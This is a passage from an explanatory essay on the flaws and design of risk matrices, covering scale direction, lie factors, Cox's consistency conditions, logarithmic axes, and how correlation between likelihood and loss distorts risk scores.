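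Most of the 30 papers number their levels upward, with 6 as the worst, but five number them downward, with 1 as the worst, and give the lowest product the highest priority. The direction of the numbering changes which outcome ranks first.

| Outcome | Probability | Loss (USD million) | Upward score | Downward score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid losses | 40% | 1 to 5 | 5 × 4 = 20 (first) | 2 × 3 = 6 (second) |
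| Well-control trouble | 10% | 5 to 20 | 3 × 5 = 15 (second) | 4 × 2 = 8 (third) |
| Blowout | 5% | Over 20 | 2 × 6 = 12 (third) | 5 × 1 = 5 (first) |

A little algebra explains the change. On a six-level scale, the downward rating is 7 minus the upward rating, so upward ratings a and b give a downward score of

(7 − a)(7 − b) = 49 − 7(a + b) + ab.

Well-control trouble and a blowout both have ratings that add up to 8, so their order depends only on the product ab. Upward scoring gives priority to the larger product and downward scoring to the smaller. This flaw comes from multiplying the ratings. Adding them would remove it by giving the same order in both directions, with severe losses first at 9 and the other two tied at 8. The flaw is therefore an exception to Thomas and colleagues' claim that the flaws they found cannot be corrected.

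A later test uses a single loss for each outcome: USD 3 million for severe fluid losses, 12.5 million for well-control trouble and 50 million for a blowout. The expected losses are then USD 1.2 million, 1.25 million and 2.5 million respectively, the reverse of the upward ranking. The blowout figure is an assumption, since its category has no upper limit. A blowout costing just over USD 20 million would have an expected loss of about 1 million, the smallest of the three, but the matrix would put it in the same category as one costing 50 million.

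All three probabilities are also exactly at the upper limits of their categories. If the estimate for a blowout rose from 5% to 6%, its upward score would rise from 12 to 18, above the 15 for well-control trouble.

The test itself moved the limits instead of the estimates. Thomas and colleagues kept the lowest probability limit at 1% and made each later limit a fixed multiple of the one before. A multiplier of 2 gives limits of 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%. With the loss categories and upward numbering unchanged, small changes in the multiplier produce these scores:

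| Multiplier | Probability limits (%) | Severe fluid losses | Well-control trouble | Blowout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15 | 1, 2.15, 4.6, 9.9, 21.4 | 6 × 4 = 24 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 4 × 6 = 24 |
| 2.20 | 1, 2.20, 4.8, 10.6, 23.4 | 6 × 4 = 24 | 4 × 5 = 20 | 4 × 6 = 24 |
| 2.25 | 1, 2.25, 5.1, 11.4, 25.6 | 6 × 4 = 24 | 4 × 5 = 20 | 3 × 6 = 18 |

Well-control trouble comes first in the top row and last in the middle one, and a blowout falls from joint first in the middle row to last in the bottom one. The estimates are the same in all three rows, and it is hard to justify preferring 2.20 to 2.15. With downward numbering, moving the limits on either axis also changed the ranking. The ranking held steady only when the numbering ran upward and the loss limits were moved. But that stable ranking, with severe fluid losses first and a blowout last, was wrong by the study's own loss figures.

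The study's last measure is the "lie factor", adapted from Edward Tufte's work on misleading graphs. It divides the proportional change in a quantity by the proportional change in its score:

lie factor = (|V₂ − V₁| / V₁) ÷ (|S₂ − S₁| / S₁),

where V₁ and V₂ are the midpoints of two categories and S₁ and S₂ are their scores. In the drilling matrix, loss category 3 has a midpoint of USD 625,000 and category 4 has one of USD 3 million. The loss grows by 380% and the score by a third, so the lie factor is 3.8 ÷ 0.333 = 11.4. A faithful score would have a factor of 1.

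Thomas and colleagues averaged the factor over each scale's categories. They say that none of the 30 papers gave enough figures for this, but they tabulate results for nine. The averages for loss range from 1 to 745, with a median of 30. Five papers also have averages for probability, which range from 3 to 5,935, with a median of 245. The loss figures would be infinite if the calculation included the open-ended top categories.

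A high lie factor shows how far wrong a reader would go by taking a rating of 4 to mean a third more than a rating of 3, not that any risks are in the wrong order. Even a regular logarithmic scale can have high lie factors. If it has five levels, each ten times the one below, its lie factors are 9, 18, 27 and 36, an average of 22.5.

### Errors that better limits would remove

Several of these faults come from poor design. "Frequent" in the military matrix and "Catastrophic" in the drilling matrix have no upper limit, and adding levels above them would reduce the compression. The original drilling matrix had loss categories of USD 1 million to 5 million and USD 2 million to 20 million, so a loss of USD 3 million fitted both. Thomas and colleagues corrected this overlap before using the matrix. The drilling matrix's limits also rise unevenly, by a factor of five and then by factors of two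 for probability, and by factors between 2.5 and 5 for loss.

A better design spaces the limits evenly on a logarithmic scale and adds the ratings. The Ministry of Defence describes matrices of this type, in which neighbouring categories usually differ by a factor of ten and the risks within one cell can differ by a factor of 100. It is possible to work out exactly how wrong their rankings can be. Write the logarithm of the probability as i + u and the logarithm of the loss as j + v, where i and j are the category numbers and u and v, each between 0 and 1, are the positions within the categories. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the expected loss is

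(i + j) + (u + v).

The matrix keeps i + j and discards u + v, which lies between 0 and 2. The discarded parts of two risks can differ by almost 2, or a factor of almost 100, so a risk more than 100 times as large as another always gets a higher total. A risk more than ten times as large never gets a lower one. When two totals differ by one, the risk with the lower total is larger only if its discarded part exceeds the other's by more than 1. If u and v are independent and evenly spread, this happens in one case in 24. These guarantees hold only if every category has an upper and a lower limit and every assessor chooses the right category.

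If the category limits are 1%, 10% and 100% for probability and USD 1 million, 10 million and 100 million for loss, the three drilling outcomes all get the same total. This is reasonable, because their expected losses differ by only a factor of about two. The false order disappears, but the matrix can no longer help anyone choose among the three.

### Errors that any finite grid must make

If the probability of well-control trouble rose from 10% to 11%, even this matrix would rank it above a blowout, although its expected loss would be USD 1.375 million and the blowout's would be USD 2.5 million. No choice of limits can prevent every such reversal. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why geometrically. With loss on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical axis, all risks with the same expected loss lie on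 a downward-sloping curve, because a larger loss must have a smaller probability to give the same product. Cell borders are horizontal or vertical, so they cannot follow these curves.

The flood and the theft lie on either side of such a border. Along the line where probability is 10%, the expected loss rises from £10,000 at the left-hand end of the cell to £100,000 at the right-hand end. A risk just below the line at the right-hand end is therefore almost ten times as large as one just above it at the left-hand end, but has the lower rating. The same kind of reversal can occur across any border between two cells with different priorities, and every grid with more than one priority has such a border.

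Narrower categories make these reversals smaller. If each limit is twice the one before instead of ten times, the lower-rated risk can be at most about twice as large as the higher-rated one. But each axis then needs 17 categories instead of five to cover a range of 100,000 to 1, so the matrix has 289 cells instead of 25. Few assessors could choose reliably among 17 levels of likelihood, and those who could would probably do better to write down their estimates.

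### Coarse sorting and what goes beyond it

Defenders of matrices can accept all this and reply that every summary loses detail, and that people still use averages even though they hide the spread of the numbers. The Ministry of Defence calls the matrix "a coarse tool which can show large differences in risk", and recommends using it early in a project to sift risks before more detailed analysis. Talbot (2018), who defends matrices, says the discussion they prompt is sometimes more useful than the rating. He agrees with Cox's advice to use them with caution and explain the judgements behind them, but complains that Cox's paper used an inferior example of consequence definitions.

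Practitioners made a similar point when Bratvold presented the petroleum study in 2013. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports that they called matrices good communication tools despite the flaws. He replied that using them means "having the wrong conversation". The study concedes that any method that gets people to discuss risks may be better than nothing.

Some real data support the defence. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, used a matrix based on British health service criteria to rate 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. They took frequencies from Canadian reports for 1987 to 1996 and assigned severities between 10 and 100,000 by judgement. The risks they rated low ranged from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold difference. But Epstein–Barr virus, rated medium, had a calculated risk of 90,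 well above every infection rated low. A reversal appeared only after they added four artificial points from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these points were rated medium even though their risks, 0.21 and 0.5, were lower than the risk of 3 for a virus rated low. Vatanpour and colleagues concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them.

The defence succeeds for a sift if the matrix has sensible limits and someone looks more closely at the risks near them. A sift should lean towards keeping doubtful cases, because a risk it wrongly drops may get no further attention, whereas one it wrongly keeps takes up some analysts' time.

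Sifting risks into categories is too coarse to rank a whole risk register. Risks in the same cell have no order, and Eight to Late compares choosing between them to flipping a coin. Risks whose totals differ by one step may be in the wrong order, and the top risks are often close together, as the drilling outcomes were.

Allocating money is harder still, because a manager needs to know how much each measure would reduce the expected loss. Suppose one measure would cut the chance of the warehouse flood from 9% to 2%, and another, at the same price, would cut the chance of the theft from 11% to 9%. The first reduces expected losses by £63,000 a year but leaves the flood in the same category. The second reduces them by only £2,200 but moves the theft down a category. A manager who judges measures by the change in category would buy the second.

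Categories also cannot be added up. According to the international standard on risk assessment, as quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, no particular number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one. Ten infections rated low in the blood study could have a combined risk of anything from 0.03 to 30. This allows what the Ministry of Defence calls "accident splitting". If the expected number of fires at a site is 0.12 a year, an assessor using the warehouse firm's limits, read as yearly frequencies, would place fire in the higher likelihood category. If she lists the site's four buildings separately, at 0.03 fires a year each, all four entries fall in the lower category, although the expected number of fires at the site is the same.

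## What a consistent risk matrix would require

Any grid with more than one priority can rank some smaller risk above a larger one, so a designer has to choose which reversals to rule out. In 2008 Cox proposed, as a minimum, that every risk given the highest priority should have a larger expected loss than every risk given the lowest. He added two conditions on how priorities change across the grid, and derived rules for colouring the cells from all three. Below, red is the highest priority, green the lowest and yellow anything between.

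### The three conditions

Weak consistency requires every risk in a red cell to be larger than every risk in a green cell. It does not restrict yellow cells, so a yellow risk may be larger than a red one. The drilling matrix did not break weak consistency by colouring an expected loss of USD 12.5 million yellow and one of USD 11.25 million red.

Betweenness requires every straight line from a green cell to a red cell, with probability and loss both rising along it, to cross at least one cell that is neither green nor red. This stops a green cell from touching the lower left corner of a red one, where a tiny rise in both estimates would move a risk from the lowest priority to the highest. The matrix in US Military Standard 882C violates betweenness because its "Remote" and "Marginal" cell, rated LOW, meets its "Occasional" and "Critical" cell, rated HIGH, at a corner. Changing the numerical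 limits of the categories would not help, because the cells would still touch. A two-by-two grid cannot satisfy betweenness.

Ideally, equal risks would have equal colours. No grid can achieve this, so Cox's consistent colouring condition requires it only at the extremes. As Eight to Late states the condition, a cell is red if it contains risks at least as large as those in other red cells and none as small as those in any green cell. A cell is green if it contains risks at least as small as those in other green cells and none as large as those in any red cell. A cell may be yellow only if it lies between a red cell and a green cell, or if it contains risks larger than some red ones and risks smaller than some green ones.

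This last condition prevents a designer from using yellow whenever a cell is hard to classify. A three-by-three grid with one green corner, one red corner and seven yellow cells satisfies weak consistency and betweenness. But the yellow cell at the bottom right contains risks as small as any in the green cell and none as large as those in the red cell, so it should be green.

### Why red cannot touch green or the lowest row

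Two lemmas follow from weak consistency alone. One is that a red cell cannot share an edge with a green cell. Moving up a vertical edge, the probability rises while the loss stays constant, so the expected loss rises. A risk just inside the green cell near the top of the edge is therefore larger than a risk just inside the red cell near the bottom, which weak consistency rules out. The same argument applies to a horizontal edge, where the loss rises and the probability stays constant. Any weakly consistent matrix with both red and green cells therefore needs at least one more colour.

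Under the other lemma, no red cell can lie in the lowest row or the leftmost column if the axes start at zero. Every cell in the lowest row includes probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, and therefore expected losses arbitrarily close to zero. A red cell in that row would thus contain some risks smaller than some of those in the green cell in the lower left corner. The same argument applies to the leftmost column, where losses rather than probabilities approach zero.

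Uncomfortably, a matrix that obeys the second lemma can never colour a catastrophe red if its probability falls in the lowest category. This result depends on that category extending down to zero. In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) reach a similar rule for weather warnings without using expected loss. They require the lowest level, no warning, throughout the leftmost column and the lowest row, because severe weather is always at least "unlikely" and any other level there would keep the public under permanent warning. The UK Met Office's matrix has yellow cells in its lowest row, which a 2014 description of the service defined as every probability below 20%, with no lower limit. In practice, the Met Office issues a warning only above some small positive probability. With that limit, the row's risks no longer approach zero, so the lemma does not apply to it.

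Both lemmas also assume that risks vary continuously. Glen Alleman, an engineer who commented on Eight to Late's account, objected that some systems have only two states, "we're OK" and "we're dead", and that red and green touch in some nuclear plant models. Eight to Late's author agreed that the conditions do not apply in such cases. If risks can fall only at a few separate points, a designer can draw the category boundaries between them.

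### The colourings that remain

If a matrix meets all three conditions and its categories have equal width and start at zero, Cox's theorem implies that the leftmost column and the bottom row are entirely green, and that the second column from the left and the second row from the bottom contain no red. Only one color pattern is then possible on a three-by-three grid. The table gives the range of expected loss in each cell, in ninths of the largest possible value.

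| Probability | Loss 0 to ⅓ | Loss ⅓ to ⅔ | Loss ⅔ to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅔ to 1 | Green, 0 to 3 | Yellow, 2 to 6 | Red, 4 to 9 |
| ⅓ to ⅔ | Green, 0 to 2 | Yellow, 1 to 4 | Yellow, 2 to 6 |
| 0 to ⅓ | Green, 0 to 1 | Green, 0 to 2 | Green, 0 to 3 |

The largest green risk is 3 and the smallest red risk is 4, so weak consistency holds. No risk in the centre cell is larger than the smallest red risk, and the cell would be green if its colour depended only on the size of its risks. It is yellow because it separates the green corner from the red one.

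For four-by-four grids, Eight to Late and Krisper both give a single pattern, in which the lowest row and leftmost column are green, the four cells at the top right are red and the rest are yellow. The conditions as stated allow at least one more pattern, in which the two lowest rows and two leftmost columns are green, only the top right corner is red and the other three cells are yellow. Green cells then contain risks of up to 8 sixteenths of the maximum, and the red cell contains risks from 9 sixteenths upwards. The cell diagonally next to the red corner is yellow for the same reason as the centre of the three-by-three grid, and the corner's two neighbours are yellow because they contain risks from both the green and the red range. Eight to Late argues for a single pattern on the grounds that these neighbours must also be red, but this follows only if the second row and column are not green.

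Krisper says that Cox allows two patterns for five-by-five grids and draws one of them, with 17 green cells and three red. Patterns with ten green cells and eight red, or with a single red corner, also meet the conditions.

| Grid | Green cells | Yellow cells | Red cells | Chance that two risks fall one in red and one in green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 12.3% |
| 4 × 4, four red | 7 | 5 | 4 | 21.9% |
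| 4 × 4, one red | 12 | 3 | 1 | 9.4% |
| 5 × 5, eight red | 10 | 7 | 8 | 25.6% |
| 5 × 5, three red | 17 | 5 | 3 | 16.3% |
| 5 × 5, one red | 21 | 3 | 1 | 6.7% |

The conditions therefore leave a designer some freedom, and the choice affects how many risks get top priority. On the five-by-five grid, between one and eight of the 25 cells can be top priority.

Organisations use far more patterns than these. *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* (Jensen, Bird and Nichols, 2022) describes a survey in which 99 English hospitals reported five-by-five matrices containing the same products from 1 to 25, but coloured in 28 different ways. Seventy hospitals used four colours, 23 used three and six used five.

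Jensen and colleagues also describe a simpler way to colour a grid. The designer draws two curves of equal expected loss, marking the edges of green and red, and colours each cell according to where most of its area lies. In their example, both axes run from 0 to 10 and the curves are at 20 and 45. The green cells contain risks up to 24 and the red ones start at 36, so the result is weakly consistent. An advantage of this method over Cox's conditions is that it requires someone to decide first what size of risk is unacceptable.

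### How many pairs the colours can rank

The last column of the larger table measures resolution, the share of pairs of risks that the colours are sure to rank correctly. Only pairs of one red and one green risk qualify, because the colours don't rank two risks of the same colour, and a yellow risk may be larger or smaller than a red or green one. If risks are spread evenly over the grid, the chance of drawing a red-green pair is twice the green share of the grid times the red share. For the three-by-three grid this is 2 × 5/9 × 1/9, or about 12%.

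Cox's figure for typical matrices was lower, "less than 10%". The formula gives a result below 10% whenever the green share times the red share is below 5%. This can happen in ordinary cases, such as a grid with one red cell, like two in the table, or a register with few serious risks. If only 5% of a register's entries are red, the chance stays below 10% however many are green. NPSA's hospital matrix has five Low cells and six Extreme cells out of 25, which gives 2 × 5/25 × 6/25 = 9.6%.

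The hospital figure would be higher if it counted more than the two outermost grades. If NPSA's categories were of equal width, every Extreme risk would also be larger than every Moderate one, and every High risk larger than every Low one. Counting those pairs raises the share that the grades put in a certain order to 34%, which still leaves about two pairs in three uncertain. Cox's figure is therefore reasonable for a matrix with three colours and a small red area, but too pessimistic for some matrices with more grades.

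### Logarithmic axes and added ranks

Equal steps suit few real hazards, because probabilities and losses often range over many orders of magnitude. Krisper points out that a scale from 0 to 100 in steps of 0.1 would need 1,000 levels, while a logarithmic one needs only four. Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, proposed logarithmic axes, arguing that they better separate hazards of very different sizes. Baybutt (2015), in *Addressing Issues in the Design and Use of Risk Matrices*, gave engineers in the chemical process industry the same advice.

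On logarithmic axes, risks with the same expected loss lie on a line that slopes down at 45 degrees. If every category on both axes is ten times the one below, one of these lines runs through the corners of all the cells on a diagonal, so those cells cover the same range of expected loss. The ranks of each cell on the diagonal add up to the same number, but their products differ. In the hospital's matrix, the oxygen failure (5, 1) scored 5 and the wet floor (3, 3) scored 9. If both hospital scales had tenfold steps, these two cells would cover the same range and should get the same score, and adding the ranks gives each of them 6.

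According to Jensen and colleagues, adding ranks requires categories that grow about tenfold at each step, and multiplying them requires roughly equal steps. Neither operation works when one axis grows tenfold and the other rises in equal steps. Suppose the probability categories are 0 to 20%, 20% to 40% and so on, and the loss categories grow tenfold from a typical £1,000 to a typical £10 million. A 10% chance of losing £10 million has ranks 1 and 5, and a 90% chance of losing £1,000 has ranks 5 and 1. Adding or multiplying the ranks gives both risks the same score, but their expected losses are £1 million and £900.

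Vatanpour and colleagues collected blood-transfusion data that allow a small test, because both axes use tenfold categories. These are the results for six of the 12 infections when the five severity levels and six frequency levels are numbered from lowest to highest.

| Infection | Severity rank | Frequency rank | Sum | Product | Calculated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein–Barr virus | 2 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 90 |
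| TT virus | 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| HIV | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Hepatitis B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 0.01 |
| Hepatitis C | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.004 |
| Bacterial contamination | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.0026 |

Multiplying the scores ties hepatitis B with TT virus, whose calculated risk is 300 times as large, and ranks hepatitis B above HIV. Of the 66 possible pairs among the 12 infections, multiplying reverses six and adding reverses none, though each method leaves 11 pairs tied. The test is easier than real use because the study gave every infection in a severity category the same severity, so only the frequencies could vary within a cell.

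### Added ratings in car safety

The automotive standard ISO 26262 follows the additive pattern with three factors. Engineers rate a hazardous situation from 1 to 3 for severity, from 1 to 4 for exposure (how often drivers meet it), and from 1 to 3 for controllability, where 3 is the hardest to control. Krisper explains that a sum of 10 gives the strictest safety level, D, and sums of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. Lower sums require only ordinary quality management. According to *Determining Risk in Automotive Applications*, the standard combines the separate ratings into a level without calculating a risk value. The levels in its lookup tables match those given by the sums.

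Of the 36 possible combinations, one leads to level D, three to C, six to B, eight to A and 18 to ordinary quality management. Multiplying the ratings would not separate these groups. Ratings of (2, 2, 2) and (1, 4, 2) both have a product of 8, but under the standard the first leads to ordinary quality management and the second to level A. Combinations with a product of 12 can lead to A or B.

Adding these ratings is right only if a step on any scale multiplies the risk by about the same factor. Krisper calls all three scales logarithmic, but the exposure examples fit only loosely. They go from "a few times a year" to once a month and then to almost every drive. If "a few" means three and a motorist drives twice a day, the first step is a factor of four and the next a factor of about 60. An engineer who moves a situation up one exposure level would then add 1 to the sum whether exposure rose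 by a factor of four or about 60.

### The error left by tenfold categories

If each rank on both scales covers a tenfold range, adding the ranks never puts two risks in the wrong order when their totals differ by 2 or more. It misorders about 1 pair in 24 when the totals differ by 1.

The figure of 1 in 24 can be worked out as a volume. On a logarithmic scale, call the lower-scoring risk's positions within its two categories u and v and the other risk's u′ and v′, each between 0 and 1. The order is wrong if

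u + v − u′ − v′ > 1.

If the four positions are independent and evenly spread, then so are 1 − u, 1 − v, u′ and v′, and the condition is that these four numbers sum to less than 1. The chance that two such numbers sum to less than 1 is ½, the area of a triangle in a unit square. For three numbers it is 1/6, the volume of a corner cut from a unit cube, and for four it is 1/24.

On a five-by-five grid with risks spread evenly over the cells, 60.8% of pairs have totals at least 2 apart, 25.6% have totals 1 apart and 13.6% tie. Only about 1% of all pairs are in the wrong order. This is a large improvement on the coloured grids, partly because it keeps nine totals instead of three colours. Colouring totals up to 5 green, 6 yellow and 7 or more red gives a weakly consistent matrix, but it is guaranteed to rank only 32% of pairs correctly, and its green and red cells meet at corners. Making 7 yellow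 as well restores betweenness but reduces that share to 19%.

### What the repair takes for granted

A logarithmic axis cannot include zero. If the lowest category nevertheless covers everything down to zero, Cox's second lemma, which bars red from the lowest row and column, applies again. Eight to Late argues, in a reply to a reader, that Cox's arguments still hold on logarithmic axes because the same matrix could be redrawn on ordinary ones. That is true of the rule against red and green sharing an edge. The second lemma holds only where a category reaches zero, so a logarithmic matrix whose lowest categories stop above zero can colour a rare catastrophe red.

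Baybutt's example matrix for accidents that could kill several people shows both cases. Its seven frequency levels rise tenfold from "≤ 1 × 10⁻⁸" a year to "≤ 1 × 10⁻²", and its four severity levels rise tenfold from one death to 1,000. The number in each cell is how many powers of ten the company must reduce the risk by. An accident that could kill up to 100 people, at a frequency of up to 1 in 10,000 years, is rated 3. Its expected loss is at most 0.01 deaths a year, and a thousandfold reduction brings that to 0.00001, the highest level the matrix tolerates. The lowest frequency level has no lower limit, and every cell in that row is tolerable, as the lemma requires. The lowest severity level is exactly one death, and three cells in that column call for a reduction.

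Each extra point in these numbers stands for a factor of ten, which gives them a meaning that a multiplied score lacks. That meaning comes from calibration, in which someone fixes a tolerable level of risk and derives the cells from it. Primatech's *Use of Risk Matrices in Process Safety* similarly advises users to know the risk model behind a matrix before they assign rankings to its cells. Few companies seem to start with a risk model. Primatech also reports that process safety has no industry or government standard for matrices, so companies build them "intuitively but arbitrarily".

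Harm that has no natural unit is harder to put on such an axis. Baybutt's matrix for individual workers has four severity levels: a first-aid case, an injury that requires time off work, a hospital stay and a death. Each level counts as ten times as bad as the one before, so the highest tolerable frequency falls from 0.05 a year for a first-aid case to 0.00005 a year for a death. A company that uses the matrix accepts that one death is as bad as 1,000 first-aid cases. It may have good reasons for another ratio, but it would then need different steps or weights to add the ranks.

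Several of Cox's objections still apply when the axes are logarithmic. Risks in the same cell have no order, and assessors can disagree about which cell a risk belongs in. Totals are a poor guide to spending, since reducing a total by 1 may save £900,000 a year for one risk and £90,000 for another. Logarithmic axes also don't address dependence between frequency and severity, which is the source of Cox's finding that a matrix can be "worse than useless".

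## Dependence between the factors and between risks

Critics who say that risk scores ignore "correlation" may mean any of three things. First, the severe risks on a list may tend to be the unlikely ones, which can make a matrix rank the list backwards. Second, the chance of an event and the size of the loss may vary together within a single risk, which makes the product of their averages too large or too small. Third, separate risks may share a cause and occur at the same time, which makes huge combined losses more likely than one would expect from the separate entries.

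### Lists on which severe risks are rare

Take a two-by-two grid on which likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, with a border at 0.5. The grid rates a risk high if both factors exceed 0.5, medium if only one does and low if neither does. Now suppose that every risk on a list has a likelihood equal to 0.75 minus its severity. Four of them might be:

| Severity | Likelihood | Rating | Expected loss |
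|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.090 |

Both medium risks are smaller than both low ones, and the same holds for all medium and low risks on such a list. The product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so expected loss peaks at 0.375 × 0.375, or about 0.141, and falls as the factors move further apart. Risks with a severity from 0.25 to 0.5 rate low and have expected losses of at least 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. All the others rate medium and have expected losses below 0.125. No risk rates high, because two factors above 0.5 would add up to more than 1.

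This is Cox's illustration of a matrix that is "worse than useless". A manager choosing between a medium risk and a low one would pick the larger half the time by tossing a coin, but never by following the grid. A risk with a severity of 0.74 and a likelihood of 0.01 has about a nineteenth of the expected loss of the largest risk on the list, but the grid ranks it higher.

Vatanpour and colleagues replace 0.75 in the example with a general constant and say that most of the medium risks are smaller than any low one. With the border at 0.5, all the medium risks are smaller than any low one for any constant between 0.5 and 1. Eight to Late makes the broader claim that a random ranking beats the matrix whenever the correlation is negative. That is too strong, because the result also depends on where the risks lie on the grid. If likelihood equals 1.25 minus severity, the correlation is still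 perfectly negative, but the risks in the middle of the line rate high and are in fact the largest.

The next table gives the share of pairs that the same grid puts in the wrong order, counting only pairs with different ratings. In each row, the risks are evenly spread over the line or area described.

| Risks on the list | Correlation | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood equals severity | 1 | 0% |
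| Likelihood and severity are independent | 0 | 8% |
| Likelihood plus severity is between 0.5 and 1 | −0.82 | 51% |
| Likelihood plus severity is 0.75 | −1 | 100% |
| Likelihood plus severity is 1.25 | −1 | 0% |

The middle row may be the closest to a real risk register, because people seldom list risks that are both unlikely and mild, and an organisation has usually dealt with those that are both likely and severe. On such a list, the grid does no better than a coin toss. A finer grid can help. The three-by-three grid that meets Cox's consistency conditions makes no mistakes on the 0.75 list, although it colours 89% of the risks green.

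### How common such lists are

Cox thought that negative correlation "may be common in practice" (quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *What's in a number?*, 2018), for example in a list that mixes rare disasters with frequent minor events. He also granted that matrices can be very useful when the correlation is positive. Vatanpour and colleagues expect a negative correlation in many, if not most, uses of the matrix, because risk management has already made the most serious hazards rarer. Rozell considers negative correlation common in terrorism assessments, but adds that assessors are unlikely to know the correlation.

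Tailings dams, which hold back mine waste, may be an exception. The consultancy SRK argues that their chance of failure is generally independent of the harm a failure would do, because the chance depends on factors such as foundations and monitoring, while the harm depends on the land and the number of people downstream. A builder might take more care above a town, which would make the correlation negative, but SRK thinks it could become positive over time. These are all judgements about particular fields, and data from real risk registers would be better evidence.

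The blood-transfusion data are a useful check because the severity and frequency of the 12 infections are strongly negatively correlated. Vatanpour and colleagues calculated a rank correlation of −0.81, where −1 means exactly opposite orders. Their matrix still made no reversals among the real infections, probably because frequency varied by a factor of about a million and severity by only 10,000, so frequency largely determined the order of the risks. The three most frequent infections were also the three largest risks. Negative correlation is a greater problem when both factors vary by similar proportions, because neither then determines the order by itself.

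A risk manager can calculate a rank correlation between the likelihood and severity ratings in a register, because it uses only their order. Krisper's claim that ordinal scales are too coarse for anyone to detect correlations between factors is therefore too pessimistic for correlation across a list. If the rank correlation shows that the severe entries tend to be the unlikely ones, that is a reason to distrust the matrix's ranking. It doesn't show how wrong the ranking is, since that depends on the real probabilities and losses.

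### When the factors of one risk vary together

Burglars may target a jeweller's shop mostly at night, when the stock is in the safe. Attackers may target a stadium mostly on match days, when it is full. Over time, the chance of an attack (T, for threat) and the loss from one (C, for consequence) move in opposite directions at the shop and in the same direction at the stadium. Suppose each site spends half its time in each of two conditions, every attack succeeds, and losses are in millions of pounds.

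| Target | Half the time | Other half | Average T | Average C | Product of averages | True expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | T = 0.9, C = 1 | T = 0.1, C = 9 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Stadium | T = 0.1, C = 1 | T = 0.9, C = 9 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 4.1 |

An assessor who averages each factor and then multiplies the averages gives both targets 2.5. To find the true expected loss, she has to multiply within each condition and then average the results. The shop's expected loss is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in one condition and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 in the other, so its average is 0.9. The stadium's is 0.1 in one and 8.1 in the other, so its average is 4.1.

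The difference between the two calculations is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together. Writing E for an average,

Cov(T, C) = E[(T − E[T])(C − E[C])].

Multiplying out the brackets and rearranging gives

E[TC] = E[T] E[C] + Cov(T, C).

At the shop, T is 0.4 above its average whenever C is 4 below its own, and 0.4 below whenever C is 4 above, so the covariance is −1.6. At the stadium it is +1.6. Adding these covariances to 2.5 gives 0.9 for the shop and 4.1 for the stadium.

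Leaving out the covariance can also reverse a ranking. If every loss at the shop were 10% larger, the product of its averages would rise to 2.75, ranking the shop above the stadium even though the shop's true expected loss would be 0.99, less than a quarter of the stadium's.

The same calculation applies if T and C are fixed but the assessor is unsure of their values. For example, she may not know whether a hostile group has money. If it does, it is more likely to attack and able to do more damage, so the covariance is positive.

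The size of the error depends on how much each factor varies. Dividing the identity by E[T] E[C] gives

E[TC] / (E[T] E[C]) = 1 + r × (s_T / E[T]) × (s_C / E[C]),

where r is the correlation and s_T and s_C are the standard deviations, a measure of spread. For the shop and the stadium, each standard deviation is 80% of the average and r is −1 or +1, so the true value is 64% below or above the product. If each standard deviation were only 10% of the average, the error could not exceed 1%. The error is therefore negligible for routine events with well-known rates, but it can be large for deliberate attacks, where assessors may be unsure of a factor by several times its value.

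Most formulas for attack risk also include vulnerability, V. With three factors, the product of the averages omits a covariance term for each pair and one more term for all three together.

### Cox's argument against the attack formula

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has used the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence to set priorities for protecting infrastructure. *Definition of Risk*, a training page from DHS's Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), calls this a "widely used approach" but doesn't specify how one variable depends on another.

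Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the formula does not adjust for correlations among its components. He is right if the three numbers are separate averages, as the shop and the stadium show. The formula omits the covariance terms, so two targets with equal scores can have very different expected losses, and a target with a higher score can have a lower expected loss. More accurate averages would not help, because the averages in the example are already exact.

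### When the product is exact

A defender can reply that the factors need not be separate averages. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, write the formula as

Risk = P(A) × P(S | A) × C,

where P(A) is the probability of an attack and P(S | A) is the probability that an attack succeeds, given that it occurs. C is the loss given a successful attack. RAND, an American policy research institute, had defined the factors in a similar way in 2005.

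If only successful attacks cause losses, and C is the average loss over successful attacks, this product equals the expected loss exactly. P(A) × P(S | A) is the probability that an attack occurs and succeeds, by the definition of conditional probability. Multiplying that probability by C gives the expected loss, so no covariance term is needed.

The stadium example shows why the average loss must be conditioned on an attack. The average chance of an attack there is 0.5, but nine attacks in ten happen when the stadium is full. The average loss given an attack is therefore 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2, not 5, and 0.5 × 8.2 gives the correct 4.1. At the shop, nine attacks in ten happen when the stock is in the safe, so the average loss given an attack is 1.8, and 0.5 × 1.8 gives 0.9.

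The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted this reply in principle. Its committee found the plain product inadequate for terrorism, where the three factors are not usually independent, but agreed that analysts could multiply conditional distributions that capture the dependence. It thought more highly of the department's models for natural hazards. For floods, analysts base each estimate on the one before, starting with how often each river flow occurs, then how high the water rises at that flow, whether the levee holds at that height, and what a flood of the resulting extent would destroy.

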